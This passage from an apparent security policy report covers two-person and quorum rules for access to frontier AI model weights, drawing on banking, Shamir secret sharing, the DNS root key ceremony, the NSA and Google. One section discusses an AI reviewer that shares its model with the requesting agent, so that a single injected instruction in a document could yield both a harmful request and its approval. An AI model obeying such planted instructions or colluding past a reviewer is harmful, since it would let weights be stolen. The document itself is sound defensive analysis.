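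Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that requiring two people to agree on offering a bribe reduced bribes when the game was repeated but made no difference in a single round. Horten points out that these bribers couldn't communicate. That might explain why the result differs from Schikora's, although the two studies also added the second person to opposite sides of the deal.

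Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied incentives in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. They paired 280 people in Germany to play a dice game, with 20 pairs for each version. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported that number. In the main version, both players earned money only if their reported numbers matched, and higher matching numbers paid more.

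Honest players would match 16.7 percent of the time. The pairs reported matches 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for 36 people who played both roles alone. When the second player received one euro regardless of the outcome, the pairs' rate fell to about 42 percent. Fixing the first player's pay had nearly the same effect. A further experiment with 236 people in the United Kingdom again found more matches when the pair's earnings depended on matching.

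Paying approvers the same whether or not they approve therefore seems worthwhile, but it's only a partial remedy. Second players on fixed pay still reported more than twice as many matches as honest rolls would produce, even though only their partners benefited from the lies.

None of these percentages measures how many engineers would help steal a model, because the participants faced no prosecution and the experimenters supplied their accomplices. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely describe the harder problem of a bank cashier who wants to swindle the employer and must first find a willing colleague. Anyone who approaches a colleague risks being reported to security, so a two-person rule is a stronger deterrent at work than in the laboratory.

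*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), which pools data from 10,923 participants, found that people were more dishonest together in laboratory studies than in field studies, and when their lies didn't hurt third parties. Co-author Margarita Leib suggests that organizations draw attention to the harm dishonesty causes. Engineers who believe that a stolen model could injure many people may be much harder to recruit than students in a dice experiment. But the analysis also found more dishonesty when financial incentives were high, and a buyer of frontier weights could offer far more than an experimenter.

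The experiments are more useful as evidence against assuming that approvers are independent. Two engineers who discuss a request privately and both benefit from its success are likely to agree more often than the multiplication rule implies. Approvers often need to ask questions, so a developer can't ban discussion. But it can have approvers ask their questions in the written request, where an auditor can read the answers, and it can choose approvers who gain nothing from approval.

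### Five doubtful approvers

The four kinds of independence often pull against one another, because the people who know a project best tend to be the ones with a stake in it. These are typical situations, though the details vary between companies:

| Approver | Reporting line | Incentives | Information | Devices and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate with the same deadline | Shared | Shared | Good | Usually separate |
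| Executive's direct report | Shared | Tied to the executive | Varies | Usually separate |
| Security officer | Separate | Mostly separate | Poor on research needs | Usually separate |
| Outside party | Separate | Separate, unless fees matter | Only what the developer provides | Separate |
| AI reviewer on the same model | Same operator | Same trained tendencies | Likely to have the same gaps | Often the same platform |

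A teammate under the same deadline can tell whether an experiment makes sense and will catch many honest mistakes. But if refusing a request would make both people miss the launch, the approver has a reason to approve it. The pair would also fail the card industry's rule if they were the only two custodians of a key. A teammate's review is reasonable for routine code that can't expose the weights. For copying the full weights or releasing a decryption key, the developer should choose a researcher from another team who has a different manager and no stake in the deadline, even if that person needs an hour to understand the request.

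A subordinate who approves an executive's request is the clearest example of an approver who isn't independent. The executive can penalize a refusal without ever making a threat. Sending the request to another department solves this for most executives, but not for the chief executive, since everyone in the company ultimately works for them. The developer could have outside directors control the approver's appointment and pay, as the Federal Reserve manual allows for internal auditors. It would be simpler to give executives no access to the raw weights, since they don't need it to run the company.

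A security officer usually reports to a different manager than the requester and may even be biased toward refusing, because a leak would damage the officer's career more than a delayed experiment would. The officer can check where a copy is going and how much data will leave, but may not know whether a researcher studying a model's internals needs every layer. If the officer asks the requester and accepts the answer, the approval adds little on that point. An independent researcher should judge the need, and the officer should judge the security risk. Adding this reviewer takes more time, so it makes sense only for dangerous requests.

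An outside party, such as an auditing firm, doesn't report to anyone at the developer. If the firm can approve requests but can't access the weights, the developer gains a check without adding another person who could copy the weights alone. The firm still needs to protect its credentials, because a thief who already controls the requester's account could use them to complete the approval. If the contract provides much of the firm's income, the firm may also hesitate to refuse the developer's requests.

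It is harder to give an outside approver the information needed to judge a request. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that drew on 39 experts, describes a similar problem for companies that test AI models. Developers restrict access because of security concerns, so the testers lack information they need to do the job well. An outside approver could judge a request to copy the weights to a new datacenter without seeing the weights, but would struggle to review a thousand lines of research code. Outside approval therefore suits rare requests that the developer can describe fully and that can wait for an answer.

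**An AI reviewer built on the same model as the requesting agent** has no career to protect, but it may share most of the agent's faults. Both learned from the same data, so a misleading argument that persuades the agent may also persuade the reviewer. If both read a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, one attack could produce both the request and its approval. If half of their failures were shared, the second check would reduce the failure rate only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent under the earlier assumptions.

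It could help to give the reviewer different instructions, show it data straight from the storage system, and hide the agent's own explanation from it. The developer can also test how independent the two are by collecting harmful requests that the agent wrongly made, submitting them to the reviewer, and comparing the approval rate with the rate for other harmful requests. A much higher rate for the agent's own mistakes would reveal a shared weakness. A reviewer built on a different company's model might do better, though similar training data could lead it to miss some of the same problems. Until a developer has such results, it would be safer to treat the agent and its reviewer as one party and require a person's approval for anything that could release the full weights.

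## How many approvers to require

Once a developer has found independent approvers, it has to decide how many must approve an action before it runs. The usual rule is an m-of-n quorum, which requires approval from any m of n eligible approvers. Under a three-of-five rule, for example, any three of five named people can approve a request.

### Three numbers that people often merge

A developer that announces "two-person control" has left three numbers open:

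- *Approvals required (m).* More approvals make theft harder but delays more likely.
- *Size of the approver pool (n).* A larger pool makes it easier to find someone who is awake and at work, but it also gives a thief more people to bribe or hack.
- *People who may make a request.* Each of them has an account from which a thief could start.

The phrase is also ambiguous about whether the requester counts. When a wire-room clerk requests a transfer and a supervisor approves it, two people are involved but only one has given approval. Counting only approvers is clearer, since a quorum of two then means the requester and two others.

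Suppose 50 researchers may request access to the weights, and a thief has a 2 percent chance of controlling each account. The chance that the thief controls at least one account is 64 percent. A developer with that many requesters should assume that a dishonest request will eventually arrive, and rely on the approvers to stop it. This is one reason to limit how many people can request access, as RAND does with caps of 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the security level.

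### Splitting a key with mathematics

Physical locks are a poor way to enforce a quorum. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, because every group of five must be blocked by at least one lock that none of them can open. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

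Cutting a secret into pieces is simpler but leaks information. If two custodians each learn half of a six-digit vault combination, either can find the rest in at most 1,000 tries instead of a million. PCI SSC, the payment-card industry's standards body, therefore defines split knowledge to require that each piece on its own convey nothing about the key.

Shamir's method achieves this by hiding the secret in a line or curve. Take a two-of-five rule and a secret number, 7. The developer picks a random step, say 3, and adds it repeatedly to the secret to make five shares. The numbers wrap around at 11, as hours do on a clock, so 13 becomes 2:

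| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

If holders 1 and 2 meet, they see that the step from 10 to 2 is 3. They go back one step from 10 and find the secret, 7. Any other pair can do the same with slightly more arithmetic.

Holder 1 knows only the number 10. The secret could be 7 with a step of 3, or 4 with a step of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one step, and the developer chose the step at random, so the share doesn't narrow down the secret.

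The five shares lie on a straight line (apart from the wrapping), and two points determine a line. For a quorum of three, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a quorum of m requires a polynomial of degree m minus 1. Any m points on the curve recover the secret, and m minus 1 points reveal nothing about it. Real keys require a much larger number than 11 for the wrapping, but the method is the same.

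Shamir recommends a pool of n = 2m − 1, such as three of five, for storing a key robustly. The owner can lose two shares and still recover the key from the other three. A thief who then steals two of those three learns nothing about the key.

The choice of m and n also determines how many custodians can block an action by refusing to approve it. A three-of-five rule requires three custodians to approve an action, and any three can block it. A five-of-seven rule requires five to approve, but three can still block.

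### Enforcing a quorum with a software rule

An approval workflow relies on an instruction to wait for a set number of approvals, with no mathematical barrier of this kind. FFIEC's *FedLine Booklet* (2003), guidance from a council of US bank regulators, shows how easily a bank could change such an instruction. Many banks used the FedLine program to send Fedwire payments. Each bank set the dollar amount above which a second operator had to verify a payment. If it entered $99,999,999,999.99, no payment needed a second operator. Another setting let the person who entered a payment also verify it.

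Split keys have the advantage that nobody can edit a setting to make one of Shamir's shares reveal the key, but this protection ends when the custodians combine their shares. Shamir imagines a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, any three of which let a machine sign a check. The machine builds a temporary copy of the signature key, uses it and destroys it. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could steal the key while that copy existed, without any executive's help.

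According to the card industry's rules, as reproduced by Securitm, loading keys through an ordinary PC can leave the key or its components exposed in the PC's memory, and someone may be able to exploit some of the weaknesses of this method without colluding with anyone. A developer should therefore have custodians combine their shares inside a hardware security module.

Even that protects only the key. Once a machine has used the key to decrypt the weights, the custodians' shares don't limit what someone with access to that machine can do. Shamir's scheme also provides no way to judge whether a request is sensible. Splitting a key is therefore useful for rare unlocking, while a software workflow is useful for judging individual requests.

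### Theft against delay

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a thief controls any given approver, and that each approver is available to answer a request 90 percent of the time. If the approvers are independent, the two kinds of failure are as follows:

| Quorum | Thief controls enough approvers | Too few approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
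| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 2 of 20 | 6.0% | Almost never |
| 3 of 20 | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 4 of 20 | 0.06% | Almost never |

With five approvers, requiring three approvals instead of two makes theft about 50 times less likely, but too few approvers are available about 19 times as often. For a developer with 1,000 requests a year, requiring two approvals would delay about one request every two years, and requiring three would delay about nine a year. Requiring four would delay 81 a year, and staff would soon start looking for ways around the rule.

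The size of the pool matters as much as the number of approvals. A developer that requires two approvals from a pool of five might expand the pool to 20 so that someone is always available. The chance that a thief controls enough approvers would then rise from 0.38 percent to 6 percent. Even if the developer required three approvals from the 20, the chance would be higher than with two from five.

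These figures apply when the thief can choose which approvers to ask. If the software instead picks two at random for each request, the thief succeeds only if they control both, which happens 0.04 percent of the time whether the pool has five people or 20. A developer can then have a large pool without weakening security. The software should also keep the same approvers for a repeated request and report the repetition, so that the thief can't cancel and retry until it picks two approvers they control.

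The 2 and 90 percent figures are illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic. A weakness the approvers share could easily matter more than whether the quorum is three or four. Absences also tend to coincide. Five approvers in the same city may all be asleep when a training run fails at 3 a.m., so spreading them across time zones may help more than adding a sixth.

### How banks set the number

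US guidance nearly always calls for two people to send an ordinary wire. *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) tells the state's local governments never to let anyone send a wire alone. *Wholesale Payment Systems* (FFIEC, 2004) sets the same minimum but acknowledges that small banks may struggle to separate duties completely. It suggests that they compensate by rotating duties and reviewing payments internally.

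A bank needs more than two people to run a two-person rule reliably. If only two employees can send and verify wires, and each is at work 90 percent of the time, the bank can't send a wire 19 percent of the time. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedPayments® Manager for the Fedwire® Funds Service via The FedLine Advantage® Solution*, a guide to the current payment software, recommends at least two transfer specialists and one supervisor.

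Banks often require a more senior approver for larger payments. FFIEC's *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures* tells examiners to check that the wire room keeps a list of authorized signatures with the amount each person may release. *Sweat the big stuff*, a trade article in Banking Exchange, recommends setting approval authority by dollar size and notifying someone at least one level above the approver. For example, if a vice-president approves a payment, a senior vice-president would hear about it at the same time, and if the payment is large enough to need the senior vice-president's approval, the chief operating officer would hear about it.

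A bank can also add another approver above a set amount, but these examples mostly change who approves, not how many. Requiring a more senior approver makes sense for credit decisions and unusual payments, where seniority may bring better judgment. It does less against theft, because a thief can take over a senior executive's account too. The notice to a higher level is more useful for weight access, because it doesn't delay the action and gives one more person a chance to object while a long copy is still running.

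### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The cryptographic key at the top of the internet's naming system has one of the best-documented quorums. When a browser looks up a website's address, a system called DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let computers check that nobody has forged the answer. Each signature depends on another above it, up to a single root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) describes how the organization responsible for the root guards that key.

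The root zone key is kept in hardware security modules inside protected facilities. Activating a module requires three of seven "crypto officers", who come from separate organizations unaffiliated with the bodies that run the root. At a ceremony, staff insert the officers' credentials into the module one at a time, and enough officers must stay while it is active. This last rule partly addresses the problem of the unlocked key, since the officers can watch what happens after they consent. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also assigns roles to a ceremony administrator, safe controllers, and internal and external witnesses.

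Recovering the key from backup is harder. A different key encrypts the backups, and IANA splits that key among seven outside shareholders, five of whom must combine their shares to use it. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share. If three of them lost theirs without anyone noticing, the remaining four could not recover the key.

The three-of-seven quorum depends partly on safe deposit boxes at the facility, which hold the officers' cards. Each officer carries a key to a box. The cards all use the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no secrecy. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the officers can't attend, staff should first try to postpone. If there is no time, they film themselves drilling the boxes open or, if circumstances permit, have the officers send in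 their keys beforehand. The operator can therefore defeat this quorum, but not without being noticed.

IANA can't recover the five-of-seven backup key by drilling open a safe. If the root key is lost and the shareholders are unavailable, IANA plans to create and publish a new root key. That wouldn't work for an AI developer, because a new key can't decrypt weights encrypted with the old one. Losing too many shares could therefore destroy a stored model unless another readable copy exists. If a key protects the only backup, the developer should worry about lost shares as well as stolen ones, and regularly test that custodians still have their shares.

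The ceremony is also slow, and IANA requires only that the organization be able to hold one with 30 days' notice. This delay is workable because the officers approve signatures up to 180 days in advance, and computers then use those signatures without them. A developer's approvers can similarly approve serving code before it goes live, so that it can run without them.

### A tiered rule for weights

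The dollar amount of a wire transfer is an obvious measure of its potential harm. For weights, the nearest equivalent is how much of the model an action could release if the requester were a thief. An action that releases nothing itself but makes a later theft possible, such as changing the code that guards the weights, should be measured by how much of the model could then be stolen.

As a rough calculation, suppose the theft of a whole model would cause $1 billion of harm, and treat the earlier percentages as the chance of theft in a year. Requiring two approvals instead of one from a pool of five lowers that chance from 9.6 to 0.38 percent and the expected annual harm by about $92 million. If the developer makes 20 such requests a year and each extra review costs $100 of someone's time, the second approval costs $2,000 a year.

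Now suppose a research session's output limit keeps the harm from a theft to $10,000. The extra approval lowers the expected harm by $920 a year but costs $100,000 for 1,000 sessions. The inputs are guesses, but the two results are far enough apart that better guesses would probably not change the conclusion.

| What a dishonest requester could take | Examples | Approvals besides the requester |
|---|---|---|
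| Only ordinary answers | Serving a user through reviewed code | None for each request |
| A small, capped part of the model | Research with a strict output limit | One |
| The whole model, now or later | Raw read access, a full copy, code with no output limit, changes to code that guards weights | At least two, from a small pool |
| Every model that one key protects | Releasing a master decryption key | Three of five custodians, using a split key |

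On the same assumptions, requiring a third approval for the whole-model actions also looks worth the money, because it would reduce expected harm by another $3.8 million. But the calculation assumes that an honest approver always recognizes a bad request, and people may look less carefully when they know that others are checking. A third approval is easiest to justify for rare requests that can wait a day. Changes to code may arrive many times a week, so it is probably better to have two people review them carefully than to add a third and have everyone rush.

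### A debugging session and a new datacenter

A researcher whose training run keeps crashing might ask for 30 minutes on a machine that holds the weights. Even a session that short would be long enough to steal a 1 TB model if the researcher could read the file and send it over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. The transfer would take about 13 minutes.

The tiered rule requires at least two approvals for this session, and these may be hard to get while an expensive cluster stands idle. It is better to reduce how much data the session can release. At RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour, a 30-minute session can release 200 KB, less than a millionth of a model that a thief has compressed to 250 GB. One approval is then enough if the developer also caps the total released across all sessions. Most debugging needs error messages and a few measurements, which fit within 200 KB. If the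 researcher needs to inspect large parts of the weights, they can do it inside the restricted environment.

A request to copy the full model to a new datacenter is far more dangerous but much easier to judge. The developer plans the copy weeks ahead, so three approvals cause little delay. An infrastructure manager makes the request. A researcher from another team confirms that the site needs this model, and a security officer checks the site's protections. A third approver compares the request with the written plan and retypes the destination. FFIEC's 2003 guidance recommended the same technique for wire transfers, with a second operator retyping at least the dollar amount. The approval should cover one named file, one destination and one copy.

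The developer can encrypt the file before sending it and have the key custodians release the decryption key only after the new site passes inspection. The three approvers and the three custodians should be different people, so that a thief needs all six as well as the requester. If the same three people did both jobs, the thief would need only four people.

Neither quorum covers what happens after the weights are copied. The copy may stay at the new site for years, and everyone who can administer the machines there becomes another possible route to the weights. The approvers should therefore ask who those people are before they agree to the copy.

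### The case for the same rule everywhere

A good argument for a uniform two-person rule is that tiers give people a reason to make an action look smaller than it is. A clerk who may send up to $10,000 alone can send a hundred payments of $9,999 and move almost $1 million. Many small extractions of weights can likewise add up to the whole model, and the danger of a piece of code is much harder to judge than the amount of a payment.

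FFIEC's 2003 guidance recommended a verification threshold of $0.00 for wire transfers, so that every payment needed a second operator, and called for boards of directors to approve any higher threshold. The zero threshold also covered messages that moved no money, because some could change the amount or account number of an earlier payment. For model weights, a close equivalent is a code change that doesn't touch the weights but changes where a copy goes.

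The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, recommends a similar minimum, with two or more privileged administrators cooperating on security-critical tasks. It doesn't say when more than two are needed.

For the most dangerous actions, a requester and one approver are too few. Under the earlier assumptions, with 50 possible requesters and one approval required from a pool of five, there is a 6 percent chance that a thief controls at least one requester and one approver. A bank can accept some of this risk because it can cap the loss on any one wire, but the harm from a stolen model has no such cap. But requiring a second person for harmless actions uses up the attention that approvers need for dangerous ones.

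The uniform rule is therefore more convincing as a minimum than as a complete policy. A developer can require one approval for any human access to the weights, however small, and keep a short list of named actions that need more. If it is unclear whether a request belongs on the list, it should need the higher number of approvals. Someone who disguises a large request as a small one then gains little, because even a small request needs another person's approval and counts toward the total output cap.

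## Administrators who control the approval system

Anyone who can edit the list of approvers, reset an approver's password, change the approval software or administer the machines it runs on can undo these quorums alone. A two-person rule for weights is therefore only as strong as the rule that governs these privileged administrators.

Under the earlier assumptions, a thief has a 0.38 percent chance of controlling two of five approvers. Suppose the thief also has a 2 percent chance of controlling each administrator:

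| Who can change the approver list | Chance that a thief can change it |
|---|---|
| Any one of 10 administrators | 18% |
| Any two of 10 | 1.6% |
| Any one of 3 | 5.9% |
| Any two of 3 | 0.12% |

If any of ten administrators can change the list of approvers alone, a thief is almost 50 times as likely to succeed by going through an administrator's account as by going through the approvers. Requiring two of the ten to make a change greatly reduces this risk, but the administrators are still the easier target. Only the two-of-three rule makes them harder to compromise than the approvers' quorum, so a developer needs to cut the number of administrators as well as require a second one for each change.

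### Who the administrators are

Barrett and colleagues use the term "infrastructure access" for the power to bypass normal controls, for example by reducing logging or changing encryption requirements. Barrett and colleagues rate this access as high risk even for data that everyone in the company may read. For a developer that rents cloud servers, it is spread across several jobs, some of them at another company:

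| Role | Employer | What the role controls | Sensible minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity administrator | Developer | Accounts, passwords and group membership | Second approval for credential resets and new approvers |
| Policy owner | Developer | Who may approve, and how many must | Approval from outside the policy owner's team |
| Approval-software engineer | Developer | The program that counts approvals | Independent code review before release |
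| Cloud account administrator | Developer | Storage permissions, networks and rented machines | Temporary access, with a second approval |
| Key administrator | Developer | Which programs can obtain decryption keys | Split custody |
| Log administrator | Developer | Records of requests and changes | A copy that the administrator can't alter |
| Support staff | Cloud provider | Tools for helping with a customer's account | The customer's consent to each access |
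| Machine and datacenter staff | Cloud provider | Physical servers and the software that divides them among customers | Encryption keys that these staff can't reach |

In a small company, one engineer may hold the first six roles. The company should then assume that engineer can take the weights alone, whatever the approval policy requires.

The provider's staff are harder to deal with because the developer doesn't hire, vet or supervise them. The developer can ask for a contract under which these staff need a second person's approval, as Google Cloud requires of its own personnel by default, but it has to take the provider's word that the rule works. Encryption gives better protection if the provider can't obtain the keys.

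Swift's rules for banks limit what any one administrator can control, according to a copy on Securitm. They apply to accounts on operating systems, network devices, hardware security modules and the software that runs virtual machines, including accounts that a bank delegates to an outside provider. The same person may not be both application administrator and security officer, or run both the network and the operating systems. Banks must also separate permissions so that nobody can bypass the four-eyes principle, and review all accounts at least once a year. A RAND list of controls for model weights is less demanding. It restricts access by role and privilege, but no entry requires a second person to approve a change of role.

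### Bank rules for IT staff and security officers

A bank's IT staff can access the records that tellers and payment clerks work with, so the FDIC says they should not initiate and process transactions. They also should not correct data errors unless the bank needs the correction to finish processing on time. Such a correction should have prior authorization if possible, and authorized staff should always review it soon afterwards.

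An AI developer can copy this rule almost directly by barring the people who run the approval system from requesting or approving access to weights. If the software loses a request, an administrator should repair the software and ask the requester to resubmit, rather than manually marking the request as approved, which would make the administrator an approver.

The FDIC's two-person rule for changes to master files is the best banking precedent for controlling changes to the approver list. Like that list, a master file holds information, such as a customer's address, that many later transactions rely on.

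The FDIC also wants software to produce a report automatically whenever someone adds or removes a hold on an account, and a designated person who had no part in the change to review it. An AI developer could use the same reports and reviews whenever someone adds an approver, lowers the number of required approvals or resets an approver's credentials.

The advice to suspend computer access during long absences applies especially to employees with high-level or remote access. An administrator on a month's leave doesn't need to add approvers, so suspending that power causes little disruption if enough colleagues can still do it.

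Swift builds a two-person rule for administrators into its software. Alliance Lite2 comes with two predefined operators, the left and right customer security officers, according to Swift's *How to create operators in Alliance Lite2*. After an officer assigns a profile to a new operator, both officers must separately approve the account before the operator can sign on. In Alliance Access, another Swift product, changing a security setting and approving that change are separate tasks, according to *Manage Security and System Parameters in Alliance Access*.

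Swift (2023) also requires software that other companies sell for connecting to the network to support four-eyes control over creating and changing operators, their profiles, and security settings such as passwords and certificates. The software must also report on its own settings. One suggested test checks whether an operator's roles would let that person both create and approve a transaction. A developer could run a similar test every day on everyone with access to the approval system, since a combination of individually harmless permissions may be dangerous.

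Requiring two officers to approve new accounts controls who gets one, but not what happens to it afterwards. The Bangladesh Bank thieves used existing operators' valid credentials, so this requirement would not have stopped them.

If an institution has only two officers and one leaves, the other may be unable to approve a replacement. Swift's training course *Online Operations Manager PKI Management* covers the minimum number of officers for each institution, the reason for having more, and how to apply the four-eyes principle to the officers themselves. Three administrators, any two of whom can act together, would be a sensible minimum for an AI developer.

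### The NSA's two-person rule

In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked classified documents that he had obtained as a contractor and system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, testified that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013).

Alexander announced a "two-man rule" that July. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and entering the server rooms that stored it would take two people. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, said the agency would also stop storing so much data in one place, according to Fox News.

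As announced, the rule required a second person to be present, which is weaker than requiring two people's credentials. Still, a fellow administrator is a better witness than most people because they can understand the commands on the screen.

The agency also planned to employ fewer administrators. IT Pro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported that automation would replace most of them. A 90 per cent cut applied to all 1,000 would have left about 100.

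The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had adopted after the leak. The agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 were complete.

The auditors found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. They visited four sites and saw unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. The equipment therefore had less protection than the policy required, even if two people had to enter the room together.

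The Department of Defense Inspector General was more critical of the NSA's effort to reduce the number of privileged users. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials said they had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. The agency removed some users' privileges and made them apply again, then treated the resulting count as a reduction. After that, the number kept rising.

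The agency also failed to reduce the number of people who could move data on removable media. According to Government Executive's (2017) summary of the findings, it had not fully put in place technology to oversee privileged users' activities.

NSA officials replied that they had needed to act quickly after the leak and had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some risks but faulted it for lacking a strategy and a way to measure completion. Their audit assessed how far the NSA had implemented its controls, so it isn't evidence of how many thefts the controls prevented.

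There is even less public evidence on the extra staff and delay involved. TheCelebrityCafe (2013), citing The New York Times, quotes Alexander as saying, "This makes our job more difficult." He gave no figure there for either.

The NSA's experience suggests that an AI developer should start by counting its administrators. Unless the developer knows who can change its approval system, it can't tell whether the two-person rule covers them all.

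### Google's controls on production systems

Google had a similar problem with engineers who keep its services running. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) assumes that each service needs 14 people to share on-call duty, so 100 services give 1,400 people potentially dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one such outage is about 1.4 percent for one team and more than 75 percent for all 100 teams.

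Google's answer was to put a program called a safe proxy between engineers and servers. In the book that contains Barrett and colleagues' chapter, Google describes how one of these proxies handles a command to stop a running service:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may run it.
3. The proxy waits for approval from a member of a second group.
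4. After approval, it runs the command and returns the result.

The servers accept administrative connections only through the proxy, except in emergencies. Without that restriction, an engineer could bypass the proxy.

The engineers who run the proxies are a new group of administrators. Czapiński and Wolafka include them in their diagrams, and the final design removes their power to act alone too. An attacker might also take over a proxy, so Google limits the damage by having the proxy pass on the identity of the engineer who sent the command and run no command under its own authority.

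Google estimates that this program of safer automation and proxies could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka write that the company classified a sample of its past outage reports and extrapolated from them. They say the savings were significantly higher than the investment, but give no amounts. The estimate covers mostly reliability, so it is little help in judging how well the controls prevent theft. It suggests, however, that a developer could recover part of the cost of these controls by having fewer accidents.

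Google checks a program's code before giving the program credentials. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes this process, as of May 2024, for software on Borg, Google's system for running jobs across its datacenters. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a record of what went into it.

When someone launches the program, Borg's central controller checks this record against a policy for that service. The controller issues the credentials the program needs to reach other services and their data only if the program complies. The check applies even if the person launching the program has permission to do so. Another process checks running programs at least once a day and alerts their owners to any that no longer comply.

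Anyone who could rewrite the policy could allow unreviewed code, so Google treats a policy change as a code change that needs review. RAND also wants code approval that nobody can bypass. Google says it applies strict automated requirements and additional manual controls to the systems that enforce the policy.

*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week. That is about 6,600 a second, far too many for people to approve one at a time.

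Adopting the system took Google considerable work. It first monitored violations without blocking them, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Lees and Chuvakin say that Google now usually enforces the rules from the start of a new project. They also found the rules hard to enforce across teams with different tools, and recommend that a central team control the route to production. That team then becomes a powerful administrator, so it needs its own two-person rule.

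Google says that iterative development of machine-learning code doesn't lend itself well to human review before deployment, and that it uses alternative controls there. This exception is especially relevant to AI developers because much of their work is of this kind. For code that runs beside frontier weights, the strict output limits RAND proposes are better than a general exemption from review.

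### Who authorizes the authorizers

Suppose two approvers must consent to each copy of the weights, and two administrators must consent to any change in the list of approvers. Someone still has to choose the administrators. A third group could do that, but then someone has to choose the third group.

A developer can avoid endless layers of approvers by requiring at least two current administrators to approve any change to the group's membership. Swift's officers and Google's policy reviews work somewhat like this. But the developer still has to choose the first administrators, and someone has to run the machine that enforces the rule. There are three plausible places to stop adding layers.

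**A founding ceremony** establishes who the first administrators are. Several people from different teams or organizations meet, create the first keys and approve the first list, while witnesses check each step against a written script. The ceremony for the internet's root key is a good model. Witnesses can confirm that each credential went to a different person, since someone who secretly kept two could later act as two administrators. But they can't see inside the computer or control what administrators do after the ceremony.

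Hardware that releases keys only to approved code guards against misuse by the people who run the machines. When a server starts, a chip computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A separate key server checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that only the first server can open.

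If the hardware works as designed, a machine administrator can shut down the approved program but can't read the weights or load them into another program. This also applies to the cloud provider's staff, which makes it the most useful of the three against them. But the fingerprint proves only that the code is on the list, so the hardware will release the key even if the reviewers missed a flaw. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever maintains the list of approved programs, so changes to that list need a quorum.

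**An outside log reader** watches what administrators do later. The approval system logs each change, and every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. A reader at another organization who kept yesterday's last fingerprint will notice the alteration.

The approval system should refuse to apply a change until the log reader's computer confirms that it has received the entry, because the reader can't notice a change that was never logged. Delaying ordinary rule changes by, say, 48 hours would also give the reader time to raise an alarm. Otherwise, the reader might learn of a false approver only after the weights were gone. Legitimate changes to the list of approvers can usually wait two days.

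As with approvers, the developer has to balance the log reader's independence against their knowledge of the work. For internal audits, Barrett and colleagues favor team reviews to spot a colleague's unusual actions and a central group to connect events across teams. An outside reader could focus on a few clear events that someone with little knowledge of AI research can question, such as a new approver, a lower quorum or a gap in the log.

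| | Founding ceremony | Hardware-held keys | Outside log reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The first keys and list of administrators | Weights on running machines | The rules after they take effect |
| When it works | Once, and when the founders' keys change | Each time a program needs the key | At every rule change |
| Whom the developer must still trust | Enough participants, and the makers of the equipment | The chip maker and the code reviewers | The reader and the software that writes the log |
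| Main drawback | Slow to repeat | Difficult to build and update | Can't stop a theft without a delay or a power to block |

A developer that can adopt only one should probably start with the log reader, because adding one doesn't require redesigning the machines that serve its models. For the most capable models, it should use all three. A thief would then need to corrupt people at several organizations, or find a flaw in the hardware or the approved code. Some trust is still necessary, but this is much better than relying on one administrator with a master password.

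### Service accounts and AI agents

Many privileged users are programs. A service account is an identity that lets a program log in and use other systems without a person present. The program that serves a frontier model needs one to load the weights, and so does the program that copies them to a new datacenter.

These accounts belong on the map of administrators because anyone who controls the program can use its permissions. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a program that logs in to many web servers with broad powers to update their settings. An attacker who steals its credentials effectively controls every server. The chapter recommends limiting the program to the one job it needs to do. A separate system should sign the new settings, so that an attacker who controls the updating program still can't send false ones.

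The program that copies the weights should be able to send only one approved file, to one approved destination. A separate system should grant the approval, and the program should not be able to change its own permissions or the list of approvers. Its credentials should expire when the job ends. Each program also needs its own account, because if several share one, no one can tell from the log which of them read the weights.

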